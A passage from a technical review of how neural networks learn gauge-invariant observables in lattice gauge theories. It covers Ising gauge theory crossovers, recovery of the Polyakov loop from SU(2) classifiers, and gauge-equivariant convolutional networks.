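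The second case is more deceptive because the switch would look like a real transition. The average plaquette fluctuates less on larger lattices, so the switch would become sharper and its position would settle at a non-zero temperature. But that position depends on where training put the threshold. A sharp change in a classifier's output is therefore not enough to establish a transition in this model, even if it sharpens with lattice size. Carrasquilla and Melko showed that a network can distinguish ground states from hot states, and did not claim to have found a transition.

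### Networks that predict the temperature

Greplova, Valenti and colleagues (2019) studied the crossover directly in *Unsupervised identification of topological order using predictive models*. They trained a convolutional network on 200,000 configurations at 100 inverse temperatures to predict the inverse temperature of each configuration. They then looked for the point where the prediction changed fastest as the true value changed. On lattices with sides from 4 to 28, this point moved logarithmically with lattice size, as the crossover should.

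To find out what the network had learned, Greplova and colleagues replaced it with a lookup table. For each energy, the table gave the inverse temperature at which that energy was most likely in the training data. The table reproduced the behaviour of the network's predictions, which suggests that the network used the energy and therefore the number of broken plaquettes. This evidence is indirect because it compares outputs without identifying what the network computes internally.

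An early version of TetrisCNN, the network whose parallel branches use patches of different shapes, gives more direct evidence. Cybiński, Enouen and colleagues (2024), in *Speak so a physicist can understand you!*, trained it to predict the inverse temperature in the same model. It had 11 branches to choose from, with patches of up to 3 by 3, and only the 2-by-2 branch stayed active. The output of that branch was

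a = 4.95W̄ − 0.322,

where W̄ is the average plaquette, and this fit accounted for 99% of the variance. The energy per plaquette is −JW̄, so the network had found the sufficient statistic for the temperature.

Cybiński and colleagues also checked the other products of links that fit into a 2-by-2 patch. As they averaged over more configurations, each product settled at a value that did not depend on temperature. Gauge symmetry requires this, because the plaquette is the only closed loop in the patch.

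The heavier training penalty on larger patches does not seem to fully explain why the network relies on the plaquette. Cybiński and colleagues varied the penalties and trained five networks at each setting, and the 2-by-2 branch usually remained dominant. When the extra penalty on large patches was weak, the networks also used some larger patches, and the selection varied more from one network to the next.

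They describe the four links in the formula first as a plaquette and elsewhere as the links that meet at a vertex. The product of the links at a vertex is not gauge-invariant, since a flip at a neighbouring site reverses one of them, so its average would be zero at every temperature. The vertex description makes sense only on the dual lattice, where plaquettes and vertices change places. They also refer to detecting a "transition" in this model, but on a finite two-dimensional lattice this can only be the crossover.

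### Three dimensions, where there is a transition

In three dimensions, the plaquette values on the six faces of each small cube multiply to 1, so an even number of the faces are broken. The broken plaquettes therefore line up face to face into closed tubes. A Wilson loop is −1 when an odd number of tubes pass through it. At low temperature the tubes are short, so only those close to the loop's edge can pass through it just once. The shortest tube surrounds a single flipped link, and *Self-correction in Wegner's 3D Ising lattice gauge theory* (2018) derives the perimeter law from such flips along the loop. At high temperature there are tubes of every length, and the Wilson loop follows the area law.

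The change between the area law and the perimeter law happens at a single temperature. Lebowitz and Pfister proved that the area law holds at all temperatures above the transition, and Aizenman (2025), in *Geometric analysis of Ising models, Part III*, later proved that the perimeter law holds at all temperatures below it.

Sehayek and Melko (2022), in *Persistent Homology of Z2 Gauge Theories*, showed the contrast between two and three dimensions without training a neural network. They treated the −1 links as points in space, joined nearby points and counted the holes in the resulting structure of lines and surfaces. The average count changed smoothly with temperature in two dimensions, but in three dimensions it had a sharp feature at the known transition, about 1.31J.

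Zhang, Melko and Kim (2017), in *Machine Learning Z2 Quantum Spin Liquids with Quasi-particle Statistics*, trained a classifier on a version of the three-dimensional theory with two parameters, λ_p, which equals J/T and multiplies the plaquette terms, and λ_b, which acts as a field on single links. Without the field, the transition is at λ_p ≈ 0.761. The network had 20 hidden units and received products of operators along short, crossing strings instead of the raw links. Zhang, Melko and Kim designed these inputs to respond to the model's two kinds of excitation.

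They first trained one network on data from just two points, λ_p = 0.25 in the confined phase and λ_p = 1.25 in the deconfined phase. It reproduced the known phase diagram reasonably well. It even gave the right answer in a third phase, where a strong field aligns the links, although it had no training data from there.

They trained separate networks at fixed values of the field to locate the transition more precisely. At λ_b = 0.2192, the network classified fewer than 0.5% of inputs as deconfined below λ_p = 0.7 and more than 99.5% above 0.8. An independent measurement of the heat capacity put the transition at 0.7553, confirming that the network had found a real transition. The network's estimate was far less precise, but it took 18 minutes of computing time, compared with about two years on a single processor core for the heat capacity. As the lattice grew, the bend in the network's output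 curve became sharper and moved towards 0.7553.

Researchers can also use neural networks to study this kind of transition without classifying anything. *Deep learning lattice gauge theories* (Apte, Ashmore and colleagues, 2024) used gauge-invariant networks to represent the ground state of the corresponding quantum theory in two space dimensions and one time dimension. The resulting critical exponents agreed with those of the Ising universality class.

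Zhang, Ginsparg and Kim (2019), in *Interpreting machine learning of topological quantum phase transitions*, asked what a classifier of the three-dimensional theory computes. They trained a network on the values of individual plaquettes on a lattice of side 12, using data from both sides of the transition, at λ_p = 0.68 and 0.83, with a weak field of λ_b = 0.1. Many hidden units contributed to the output, so the researchers could not read a formula directly from the network.

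They therefore simplified the network in steps. Whenever two plaquettes had a strong joint effect on the output, they added their product as a new input. They removed new inputs that contributed little and gradually reduced the number of hidden units to as few as three, while checking that the network still performed well. The remaining products all came from neighbouring plaquettes, which combine into a larger Wilson loop, and these products had larger weights than the single plaquettes.

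Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the network recognizes deconfinement from larger loops, but the evidence is limited. Only λ_p differs between the two classes, so a threshold on the sum of all the plaquettes would be the best possible classifier, and larger loops were unnecessary. A configuration with many intact plaquettes also has many intact pairs, so the two kinds of input carry much of the same information, and the size of a weight does not reliably show how much the network depends on either. The method also allowed products of only two plaquettes, so the loops it could find had at most eight links. The difference between an area law and a perimeter law becomes clear only in much larger loops.

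## How was the Polyakov loop recovered from a network trained on SU(2) gauge fields?

Unlike the two-dimensional Ising gauge theory, the four-dimensional SU(2) theory has a transition at a finite temperature and a known order parameter, the Polyakov loop. Wetzel and Scherzer simulated it on a lattice with two time steps and eight sites in each spatial direction. Each of the 1,024 sites has four links, and each link is described by four numbers, a, b, c and d, so a configuration contains 16,384 numbers. They generated 600 configurations at each of 26 couplings from β = 1 to β = 3.5. A direct calculation from the configurations put the transition at β = 1.880 ± 0.025, with the confined phase below it.

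### A signal that does not follow the loop

Wetzel and Scherzer first looked for a transition without labels. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the inputs that vary most across the data. They reconstructed each configuration from two such sums and measured the error. The error and the size of the two components indicated a transition between β = 1.8 and β = 2.2, but the components did not correlate with the Polyakov loop.

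Gauge symmetry explains the missing correlation. Suppose we colour the sites like a checkerboard and apply the gauge matrix −1 at every black site. Every link then changes sign, and so does every weighted sum of links, while the Polyakov loop stays the same. So for any given value of the loop, a component is equally likely to be positive or negative.

The signal itself probably comes from the short time direction. Principal component analysis uses only averages of products of two inputs, and for most pairs of links gauge symmetry makes these averages zero. The two time links at one point in space are an exception. One runs from time step 0 to time step 1 and the other runs back, so they join the same two sites and together form the Polyakov loop L = tr(U₀U₁). Averaging over gauge transformations gives

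⟨a₀a₁⟩ = ⟨L⟩/8,

and −⟨L⟩/8 for the products of the b's, the c's and the d's. The sum (a₀ + a₁)/√2 then has variance 1/4 + ⟨L⟩/8, which grows when the average loop becomes positive. If ⟨L⟩ is about 1, two components of this kind reduce the mean squared error by roughly 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Wetzel and Scherzer plotted the error in units of 10⁻⁵, so the size is about right, although they do not offer this explanation themselves.

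They ruled out an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. To reconstruct raw links, it would have to reproduce one arbitrary member of a gauge orbit.

### Shrinking the patch

They classified the phases with the correlation-probing network, which applies the same local function f to every patch of the lattice and averages the results. They trained it on couplings from 1 to 1.2, labelled as one phase, and from 3.3 to 3.5, labelled as the other. Then they reduced the patch size. The first number in each patch size below is its extent in time.

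| Receptive field | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 × 8 × 8 | 0.00010 | 0.00026 |
| 2 × 1 × 1 × 1, no hidden layers in the prediction network | 0.00000022 | 0.00000043 |
| 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 0.6620 | 0.9482 |
| Baseline | 0.6931 | 0.6931 |

Every patch that covered both time steps gave a validation loss below 0.0003. With a single site, the network did slightly better than the baseline on its training data and much worse on new data, so it had mostly memorized noise. The four links that start at one site lead to four different neighbours and contain no closed loop, so any function of them has the same average in both phases.

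The smallest patch that worked covers one point in space at both time steps. It contains eight links, or 32 numbers. The prediction network needed no hidden layers for this patch, so the latent prediction has the simple form

ξ = w · (average of f over all 512 points) + b.

### Reading off the formula

To find f, Wetzel and Scherzer split each configuration into its 512 patches, gave each patch its configuration's label, and trained a new network on single patches. A single patch is much weaker evidence of the phase than a whole configuration, but splitting them gave 512 times as many examples.

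They then fitted a polynomial in the 32 numbers to the new network's latent prediction, using 1% of the data for the fit and another 1% to check it. A second-order polynomial worked best. It has 561 terms: a constant, 32 linear terms and 528 quadratic ones. Four of these terms were far larger than the others that Wetzel and Scherzer print:

7.38 a₀a₁ − 7.23 b₀b₁ − 7.30 c₀c₁ − 7.46 d₀d₁.

All eight numbers belong to the two time links. The other printed coefficients are 0.25 and −0.29. The four large coefficients differ from their average size by less than 2%, which Wetzel and Scherzer attribute to approximation errors. If these four were equal in size, the expression would be about 3.67 times the Polyakov loop L.

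This formula describes the network trained on single patches, not the classifier trained on whole configurations. In an appendix, they therefore copied the weights of a trained classifier into a network that acts on one patch, and fitted its output directly. The four leading coefficients were −26.8, 26.6, 27.7 and 27.9, and the largest other printed coefficient was −2.5. The signs are opposite to those in the formula, but the prediction network multiplies the average by −0.71, which cancels the difference. So the classifier had learned the same combination of links, although less cleanly.

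### What the patch already decides

Very few functions of a patch this small are gauge-invariant. Each of its six spatial links ends at a site that no other link in the patch touches. A gauge transformation at that site can turn the link into any SU(2) matrix without changing the rest of the patch, so a gauge-invariant function can't depend on that link.

Only the two time links remain. A gauge transformation can set one to the identity, which leaves a single matrix P, the product around the loop. The remaining gauge freedom changes P to ΩPΩ†, and two SU(2) matrices are related in this way exactly when they have the same trace. Every gauge-invariant function of the patch therefore depends only on L. This argument doesn't require Lévy's theorem about Wilson loops on a whole lattice.

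The network's f doesn't have to be gauge-invariant, but the best f is gauge-invariant because the orbit-averaging argument also applies to f when the prediction network has no hidden layers. Gauge symmetry and the receptive field therefore determine the learned quantity up to a function of one variable.

Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, treats a trained classifier as one of a class of functions that encode the same concept. For example, a threshold on the Polyakov loop L and the corresponding threshold on L³ always give the same decision. An interpretation can therefore recover the concept, but generally not the network's exact formula.

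The quadratic fit could not have revealed a more complicated function of L either. With two time steps, L is a second-order polynomial in the link entries, and the only gauge-invariant second-order polynomials in the 32 numbers have the form aL + b, where a and b are constants. Adding third-order terms would not help, because they change sign under the checkerboard transformation. L² is fourth-order, and a fourth-order fit would have 58,905 terms. Wetzel and Scherzer's plot of ξ against the Polyakov loop for whole configurations is better evidence that the dependence is close to linear, because it shows a strong correlation between the two.

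The regression shows that training found the gauge-invariant combination, because the architecture does not require the four coefficients to have equal sizes or the correct signs, or the spatial links to drop out. Wetzel and colleagues single this out as one of two very successful interpretations of phase classifiers. The interpretation is convincing for the small patch, where no other loop was available.

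The evidence is weaker for the network that received the whole lattice. Its latent prediction was also strongly correlated with the Polyakov loop, but this network could have used plaquettes instead. Half the trace of a plaquette averages roughly 0.26 at the lower training couplings and 0.76 at the higher ones. Because the lattice has 6,144 plaquettes, their average varies by less than 0.01 between configurations at the same coupling. A threshold on this average would therefore classify the training data almost perfectly. The average plaquette and the Polyakov loop both increase with β, so the correlation can't show which one the network used. Comparing configurations at a single coupling would distinguish between the two.

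The estimated transition does not distinguish them. The full-lattice network gave β = 1.97 ± 0.10 and the small-patch network gave 1.99 ± 0.10. A threshold halfway between the two plaquette averages would also give a value near 2.

### Only one sign of the loop

Both estimates are higher than the direct value of 1.880 ± 0.025, though only by about one standard error. Wetzel and Scherzer attribute the difference to starting their simulations with every link set to the identity matrix, which put every Polyakov loop at its maximum, L = 2. At large β, a simulation rarely moves from mostly positive loops to mostly negative ones. The deconfined training configurations were therefore biased towards positive loops, although centre symmetry makes both signs equally probable.

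This bias affects the recovered formula as well as the estimated transition. A centre transformation turns a deconfined configuration with an average loop of 1.2 into an equally probable one with an average of −1.2. The formula is linear in L, so it scores the second configuration lower than a typical confined one, whose average loop is near zero. It would therefore classify the second configuration as confined with very high confidence.

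A rough calculation shows how unbiased data would change the result. Deep in the confined phase, the matrix around each loop is almost uniformly distributed over SU(2). In the deconfined phase, neighbouring loops tend to have similar values, and the simplest approximation represents their influence on one loop as a factor exp(hL), where h is a positive constant. The best latent prediction for a single patch is the logarithm of the ratio of the two distributions, which is hL plus a constant and so matches the linear formula.

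If half of the deconfined configurations had negative loops, the factor would be the average of exp(hL) and exp(−hL), which is cosh(hL). The best prediction would then be ln cosh(hL) plus a constant, where ln cosh(hL) is even in L and proportional to L² for small L. A network could still classify the configurations, for example by averaging L² over the lattice or by using the absolute value of the average loop. But a quadratic regression on single patches would detect almost no signal, because L² is of fourth order in the link entries. The clean formula depended on the biased starting point as well as on the short time direction.

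### Longer time directions and SU(3)

The loop quickly becomes harder to read off as the number of time steps grows. The trace of the product has four terms with two steps but 64 terms with four steps, each a product of four numbers. The patch for four steps contains 16 links, or 64 numbers, and a full fourth-order polynomial in them has 814,385 terms. Even if one knew in advance that only the time links mattered, the polynomial would still have 4,845 terms.

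Boyda, Chernodub and colleagues (2020), in *Machine-learning physics from unphysics*, studied SU(2) and SU(3) lattices with two and four time steps. They changed the task by training their network to output the Polyakov loop, which they had already calculated for each training configuration, instead of giving it phase labels. The experiment therefore tests whether a network can compute the loop from raw links, not whether it would learn to use the loop to tell the phases apart.

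For two time steps, the network had one convolutional layer with 16 filters, each covering both time steps at a single point in space. It then averaged over the lattice and combined the results linearly. Four time steps required a second convolutional layer, with 256 filters in the first layer and 32 in the second. Boyda and colleagues stress that the filters' shape determines which observable the network can extract. As in the smaller SU(2) patch, the only closed path in the receptive field winds around the time direction. For SU(3) the trace is a complex number, so they trained on its real and imaginary parts separately.

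All 9,000 training configurations for a given lattice came from one coupling, β = 4 for SU(2) and β = 10 for SU(3), both far from the transition. At β = 4 the SU(2) lattice spacing is about 0.0016 femtometres, so a lattice would need roughly 300 sites per side before confinement could appear, and the largest lattice had 32. Boyda and colleagues applied the network to 100 new configurations at each of several lower couplings. Its average output agreed with the directly calculated Polyakov loop within statistical errors, including around the transition.

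This extrapolation works if the network has learned to multiply the matrices, since the formula for the loop is the same at every coupling. Boyda and colleagues found that the training data had to include configurations from different vacuum sectors, which for SU(2) means both signs of the loop. This is probably because local loops take both signs in the confined phase, so a network trained mostly on positive loops would have to extrapolate to negative ones. They did not extract a formula for the longer lattices. Instead, they inferred that the network multiplies the links around the loop because its output agreed with the true values and because of the shape of its filters.

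They also applied random gauge transformations to 100 SU(2) configurations at β = 2.5 and found that the predicted order parameter stayed the same within its uncertainty. This is a weak test if one looks only at the average prediction, because a well-mixed simulation already produces all members of a gauge orbit with equal probability. Further random transformations therefore leave the average of any function unchanged, even one that isn't gauge-invariant.

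Gerasimeniuk, Chernodub and colleagues (2021), in *Applying machine learning methods to prediction problems of lattice observables*, compared predictions with true values one configuration at a time, for SU(3) on a lattice with four time steps and 32 sites per side. This is more informative than comparing averages, because a network could get the average right while making errors that cancel between configurations. They trained on equal numbers of configurations from each vacuum sector.

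The method still requires simulating the transition region, because the network needs configurations from each coupling where it makes a prediction. Anyone who has those configurations can calculate the Polyakov loop directly. The method would be more useful for observables that take a lot of computation even when configurations are available.

### Using loops as the input

Palermo, Anderlini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning approaches to the QCD transition*, removed the gauge redundancy before training by calculating the Polyakov loop at every point in space and giving the resulting three-dimensional map to an autoencoder. The map is the same for every member of a gauge orbit, which avoids the problem that had led Wetzel and Scherzer to reject autoencoders. But because the network was given the loop, it could not learn to compute it from the gauge fields.

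The autoencoder, trained without labels, compressed each map to a single number. For SU(3), this number took one value below the critical temperature and three above it. The centre of SU(3) has three elements, so breaking centre symmetry produces three equivalent deconfined states. The autoencoder had therefore preserved the distinction between equivalent states, which a biased SU(2) data set obscures.

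Palermo and colleagues also subtracted the average loop from each map and rescaled what remained. When training fixed the target number for some of the coldest and hottest configurations, the network still detected the transition, but slightly less precisely. The spatial pattern of the loops therefore contains information about the phase beyond their average.

They then analysed simulations that included quarks. Quarks break centre symmetry, so the Polyakov loop is no longer an order parameter, and the transition becomes a smooth crossover. The compressed number changed gradually, suggesting a boundary near 1.5 times the accepted crossover temperature. As in the two-dimensional Ising gauge theory, finding such a boundary does not show that there is a phase transition.

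*Breaking Free with AI* (Ermann, Baker and Anber, 2023) provides a useful check for such cases. It studies a form of SU(2) theory with one short spatial direction, where a two-dimensional model of arrows can describe the deconfinement transition. The energy includes a term proportional to cos(pθ) for each arrow's angle θ, where p depends on the matter in the theory. Convolutional networks located the transition well for p = 2, which corresponds to the theory without matter, and for p = 4. Changing the range of training temperatures barely affected the estimates.

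For p = 1, where matter breaks centre symmetry completely, no conventional order parameter exists. The network still predicted a transition temperature, but the value shifted with the training range, as one would expect if the threshold depended on the training data instead of on a change of phase.

A network can locate deconfinement even if its input does not contain the Polyakov loop. *Topological defects and confinement with machine learning* (2020) studied a three-dimensional U(1) theory, where the links are complex phases instead of matrices, and trained a network to predict the average loop from maps of magnetic monopoles, which are point-like defects in the gauge field. On larger lattices, the predicted loop differed from the true one, but the two curves had inflection points at nearby temperatures, so a prediction can locate the transition fairly well without reproducing the order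 parameter.

### Learned gauge observables since 2025

Recent networks often have gauge symmetry built in, which changes what they have to learn. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) describes layers that build larger loops by combining plaquettes. Because these loops can all shrink to a point and a Polyakov loop cannot, a separate layer calculates the Polyakov loops directly. A deconfinement classifier with this layer would receive the order parameter as an input, but whether the classifier used it instead of the plaquettes would still be an open question.

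*Wilson loops with neural networks* (2026) applies networks to a related quantity, the energy of a pair of static charges. It also traces the trained network's operations in an explicit algebra of paths to show which paths the network combined. This reveals the learned observable more directly than fitting a polynomial to the network's output, but the study does not address the deconfinement transition.

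*Detecting Multiple Phase Transitions in Lattice Systems with Intrinsic Dimensions* (Mei, Hatsuda and colleagues, 2026) shows that gauge redundancy can hide a transition from a method that uses raw links. For a four-dimensional U(1) theory with a charged scalar field, they estimated the number of independent directions in which configurations vary, using the distances from each configuration to its two nearest neighbours. With the raw variables, the estimate stayed almost constant across two transitions. It matched the value for 20,000 gauge-transformed copies of a single configuration, so it measured the gauge orbit rather than physical differences between configurations.

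When Mei and colleagues used plaquettes instead, the estimate dropped sharply near the transition out of the confined phase. Their lattices had at least four sites in every direction, so they contained no closed loop of only two links, unlike the SU(2) lattice on which principal component analysis found a signal. The researchers name SU(2) and SU(3) as the next theories to study.

A network may also be able to detect what causes confinement. One leading proposal attributes confinement to centre vortices, thin structures that multiply any SU(2) Wilson loop around them by −1. If vortices pierce a plane at random with density ρ, a loop of area A averages exp(−2ρA), which is an area law. Smith, Fernández-Ramírez and colleagues (2026), in *First steps towards gauge-independent vortex identification through machine learning*, trained an ordinary convolutional network to find such vortices from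 raw SU(2) links. They inserted between 2 and 24 vortices at known positions on a two-dimensional 24-by-24 lattice, then applied gauge transformations, noise and smoothing.

When the vortices stood out clearly from the noise, the network misclassified fewer than 1% of plaquettes. With 24 vortices, this is much better than a network that never reports a vortex, which would be wrong on about 4% of plaquettes. With two vortices, such a network would be wrong on only 0.35%, so an error rate below 1% does not by itself show that the trained network can detect them.

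Smith and colleagues also used mild gauge transformations, drawing the rotation angles from a distribution at most 0.3 radians wide. This leaves most links close to 1 or −1 before the other distortions. In an ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, gauge transformations make each link uniformly distributed over SU(2), so a network trained on links near 1 or −1 may not work there. Smith and colleagues plan to move to three and four dimensions, where the theory produces vortices by itself, and to test whether the vortices the network finds account for the full string tension.

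## Can a network be accurate without being gauge-invariant?

A network can do well on ordinary test data and still give different answers for physically identical configurations. Favoni, Ipp and colleagues (2021), in *Lattice gauge equivariant convolutional neural networks*, showed this with ordinary convolutional networks trained to predict Wilson loops from SU(2) configurations. They applied gauge transformations to the inputs and measured how much the predictions changed.

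Predicting the value of a loop is harder than classifying a phase, because a classifier's output only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. A phase classifier can therefore violate gauge symmetry more strongly than a loop predictor before its accuracy drops.

### Errors grow with the size of the loop

The training set contained 10,000 configurations of an 8-by-8 lattice, at couplings from β = 0.1 to β = 6. For each configuration, a network had to predict half the trace of a Wilson loop of a given shape, averaged over all positions on the lattice. Favoni and colleagues trained 2,680 ordinary networks, ranging from a few hundred to about 100,000 parameters.

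The table gives the lowest median error any design reached on new 8-by-8 configurations, with ten training runs per design. A network that always predicted the average value would have an error equal to the variance.

| Loop | Input | Variance of true values | Mean squared error | Error as share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | links | 0.060 | 0.019 | 31% |
| 1 × 1 | links and plaquettes | 0.060 | 0.00000002 | almost 0 |
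| 1 × 2 | links and plaquettes | 0.045 | 0.0020 | 4% |
| 2 × 2 | links and plaquettes | 0.020 | 0.0037 | 19% |
| 4 × 4 | links and plaquettes | 0.0048 | 0.0048 | 100% |

When the input contained only the links, most network designs did no better than predicting the average, even for a single plaquette. Adding the plaquette matrices to the input made the single-plaquette task trivial because the input then contained the answer. Even the best design learned nothing useful for 4-by-4 loops.

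### The average plaquette as a substitute

The networks' error was only 4% of the variance, but they may have computed something simpler than the 1-by-2 loop. In two dimensions the plaquettes fluctuate independently, so at each coupling β the average 1-by-2 loop is the square of the average plaquette. A network that squares the average plaquette would get the dependence on β right but miss most of the fluctuations between configurations at the same β.

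For independent plaquettes at the couplings in the data, we estimate that this rule would have a mean squared error of about 0.002 on an 8-by-8 lattice and about 0.00003 on a 64-by-64 lattice. The best ordinary networks had errors of 0.0020 and 0.00004. The error on the larger lattice is only 0.1% of the variance, so a network can look very accurate without computing the loop it was trained to predict. Favoni and colleagues suggest that the error fell on larger lattices because the networks averaged over the whole lattice, which fits this explanation.

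The rule also explains the failure on 4-by-4 loops. Even at β = 6, the average plaquette is only 0.76, so a 4-by-4 loop averages 0.76¹⁶, or about 0.01. The loop's average is close to zero at every coupling in the data, and nearly all of its variance comes from fluctuations that cannot be inferred from the average plaquette.

### Random and adversarial gauge transformations

The average plaquette is gauge-invariant, so a network that computed exactly this would pass any test of gauge symmetry, but the trained networks did not pass. Favoni and colleagues tested their best ordinary network for the 1-by-2 loop by transforming each test configuration in two ways.

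First they applied 200 random gauge transformations, which leave the true value of the loop unchanged. The network's prediction changed by up to 16%.

They then searched for the gauge transformations that changed the network's prediction the most. A gauge transformation of an SU(2) configuration has three adjustable numbers per site, or 192 on an 8-by-8 lattice. Starting from random values, they used the gradient of the network's output to adjust these numbers step by step, either raising or lowering the prediction as far as possible. They ran five searches in each direction for every configuration. These adversarial transformations changed the prediction by up to 79%.

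A simple model shows why the two tests can differ so much. The matrix around a plaquette can be written as a·1 + i(bσ₁ + cσ₂ + dσ₃). A gauge transformation leaves a unchanged and rotates the vector (b, c, d). In this model, the network computes the correct answer from a but adds a small multiple of the average of b over the 64 plaquettes. If the matrices are uniformly distributed over SU(2), random rotations make this average scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the largest of 200 tries would be near 0.18. An adversary can rotate every vector to point along the b axis, which raises the average to about 0.85. That is close to five times the largest random value, similar to the ratio between 79% and 16%, although a real network is more complicated.

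The configurations that an adversary finds are as probable as any other members of the gauge orbit. But they make up such a tiny fraction of the orbit that a simulation almost never produces one. Test accuracy therefore measures how a network behaves on typical members of an orbit. Boyda and colleagues had checked gauge invariance with random transformations, but Favoni and colleagues point out that this check can underestimate a network's sensitivity.

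### A network that cannot break the symmetry

Favoni and colleagues designed an alternative whose layers respect gauge symmetry whatever their weights. Such a network is called gauge-equivariant, because a gauge transformation of its input transforms the output of every layer in a known way. Theirs keeps two kinds of data: the original links and a set of matrices W(x) attached to the sites. At first these are the plaquettes that start and end at x. Under a gauge transformation Ω, each changes to

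W(x) → Ω(x) W(x) Ω(x)†.

An ordinary convolution would add up matrices from neighbouring sites. That would break the symmetry, because the matrices at x and y change with different Ω's. The equivariant convolution first carries each matrix to x along the links, a step known as parallel transport:

W′(x) = Σ ω U W(y) U†.

U is the product of the links on the straight path from x to y, and the ω are trainable weights. Under a gauge transformation, U becomes Ω(x) U Ω(y)†, so the Ω's at y cancel and W′(x) transforms like any other matrix at x. The layer uses only straight paths along the lattice directions because the shortest path between other pairs of sites isn't unique. Several stacked layers can reach the remaining sites.

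A bilinear layer then multiplies pairs of matrices at the same site and adds up the products with trainable weights. The Ω's between the two factors cancel, so the result again transforms correctly. Applying a non-linear activation function to each matrix entry would break the symmetry, but the network can instead multiply the whole matrix by a gauge-invariant number, such as its trace if that is positive and zero otherwise. At the end, the network takes the trace of each matrix to get an invariant number, which ordinary layers can process without breaking the symmetry.

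Two neighbouring squares show how the layers build a larger loop. Let A, B and C be the sites along the bottom, with F, E and D directly above them. Write AB for the matrix on the link from A to B, so that BA is its inverse. The plaquettes of the left and right squares are

AB·BE·EF·FA and BC·CD·DE·EB.

The first starts at A and the second at B. The convolution carries the second to A, which gives AB·(BC·CD·DE·EB)·BA. The bilinear layer multiplies this by the first plaquette:

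AB·BC·CD·DE·EB·BA·AB·BE·EF·FA = AB·BC·CD·DE·EF·FA.

BA cancels AB, and then EB cancels BE. The result is the 1-by-2 loop around both squares.

*Preserving gauge invariance in neural networks* (Favoni, Ipp and colleagues, 2021) extends this to a proof by induction. The proof assumes that the layers can build every loop that can shrink to a point and encloses n − 1 squares. A loop around n squares is the product of a loop around n − 1 of them and one plaquette carried to the starting point. Convolutions carry the plaquette and a bilinear layer multiplies it by the smaller loop, so the layers can build the larger loop too. The network can also build loops that wind around the lattice if its input includes the straight Polyakov loops.

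Each pair of layers can double the enclosed area by combining loops of equal size, which is faster than adding one square at a time, so four pairs are enough for a 4-by-4 loop. On new 8-by-8 configurations, the best equivariant designs had median errors of 8 × 10⁻⁹ for 1-by-2 loops, 3 × 10⁻⁸ for 2-by-2 loops and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for 4-by-4 loops. The smallest network for 1-by-2 loops had 35 adjustable parameters. Gauge transformations changed the predictions by about one part in a million, which is rounding error.

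The comparison favours the equivariant network, since its layers perform exactly the operations that build Wilson loops. It also learned from the loop's value at every site, while the ordinary networks learned from one average per configuration. This difference in training data does not seem to explain the gap in performance, because Favoni and colleagues also trained four ordinary designs site by site, and these did worse than they had when trained on averages.

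Exact gauge invariance does not determine which loops a network uses. On an infinite two-dimensional lattice, there are 28 different traced loops with eight links and 47,646 with 16. In four dimensions, there are more than three billion with 16 links. An equivariant network with two pairs of layers and 13,521 weights could combine 16,725 different loops.

### Newer equivariant and loop-based networks

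The original network is equivariant under translations of the lattice but not rotations or reflections. Aronsson, Müller and Schuh (2023) added these symmetries in *Geometrical aspects of lattice gauge equivariant convolutional neural networks*. *Generalizable Equivariant Diffusion Models for Non-Abelian Lattice Gauge Theory* (2026) uses the same convolutions and bilinear layers to generate configurations. A diffusion model starts from noise and gradually removes it, and the equivariant network gives the direction of each step. The network also takes the current diffusion time as input, in a form that preserves the symmetry.

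For theories whose link variables commute, Rayat and Chern (2026) use a simpler method in *Graph Neural Networks in the Wilson Loop Representation*. They discard the links before training and give the network only loops. Each site starts with the values of the four plaquettes around it. The network then repeatedly updates each site's values from its own and its neighbours', so information spreads one step at a time. Two winding loops enter separately and reach every site at once. Together, these inputs identify the gauge orbit completely, as the count of independent loops showed.

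The method was tested on particles that hop between the sites of a 20-by-20 lattice and pick up the link variable at each hop. Their energy depends on how the plaquettes are arranged across the whole lattice, not just on the plaquette average, so predicting it is harder than predicting the energy of the gauge field alone. For Z₂ links, the mean squared test error was 0.0079 for the energy per site and 0.000017 for the particle density at each site.

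A network that receives only gauge-invariant inputs cannot use gauge-dependent information. For example, a classifier of the two-dimensional Ising gauge theory that takes plaquette values as input could compute the average plaquette with a single weighted sum.

The method doesn't carry over directly to matrices, because the traces of individual plaquettes omit their relative orientation. Rayat, Li and Chern (2026), in *Gauge-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Lattice Gauge Theories*, therefore keep matrices on both the sites and the links. Their network parallel-transports messages between neighbouring sites along the links, as in Favoni and colleagues' convolution, but it also updates the link matrices in each layer. Within a layer, it uses gauge-invariant numbers such as traces only to rescale whole matrices. It reduces the matrices themselves to traces at the output, where it also receives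 the Polyakov loops.

In one test, Rayat and colleagues have the network predict the action of SU(3) configurations, which they present as a test of whether it can discover the relevant loops without being told the formula. But the matrices on the sites start out as plaquettes, and the action is a sum of their traces, so the network has to learn to add up the traces but doesn't have to find the loops.

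### Gauge-fixed training data

Researchers can also remove the redundancy by gauge fixing, which transforms every configuration to a standard form before training. In the Ising gauge theory on a periodic 16-by-16 lattice, for example, they can work upwards row by row and choose the flips so that all vertical links become +1, except those that join the last row back to the first. In 240 of the 256 plaquettes, both vertical links are then +1, so the plaquette is the product of its two horizontal links.

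The remaining 272 links form 36,856 pairs, compared with 2.8 billion sets of four in the original data. A dense network might therefore succeed on gauge-fixed configurations even though it failed on the original ones. The rule still allows flipping at every site in a column at once, which leaves the vertical links unchanged. This flips both links in a pair or neither, so their product stays the same.

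As with a single square, a network trained this way isn't gauge-invariant, and it would fail on randomly transformed configurations unless someone fixed the gauge first. The fixing step and the network together form a gauge-invariant classifier if any remaining gauge freedom doesn't affect the network's output.

This condition is harder to guarantee for matrices. A common choice is Coulomb gauge, which brings the spatial links as close to the identity as possible. Computers find it by an iterative search, which can stop at different local optima for two members of the same orbit.

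*Wilson loops with neural networks* uses a gauge-equivariant network to calculate the energy of a pair of static charges without fixing the gauge. Physicists often calculate this energy using open lines of links in Coulomb gauge, which give a clearer signal than ordinary Wilson loops. The network performed as well as the Coulomb-gauge method.

### Hiding order behind a fixed pattern of signs

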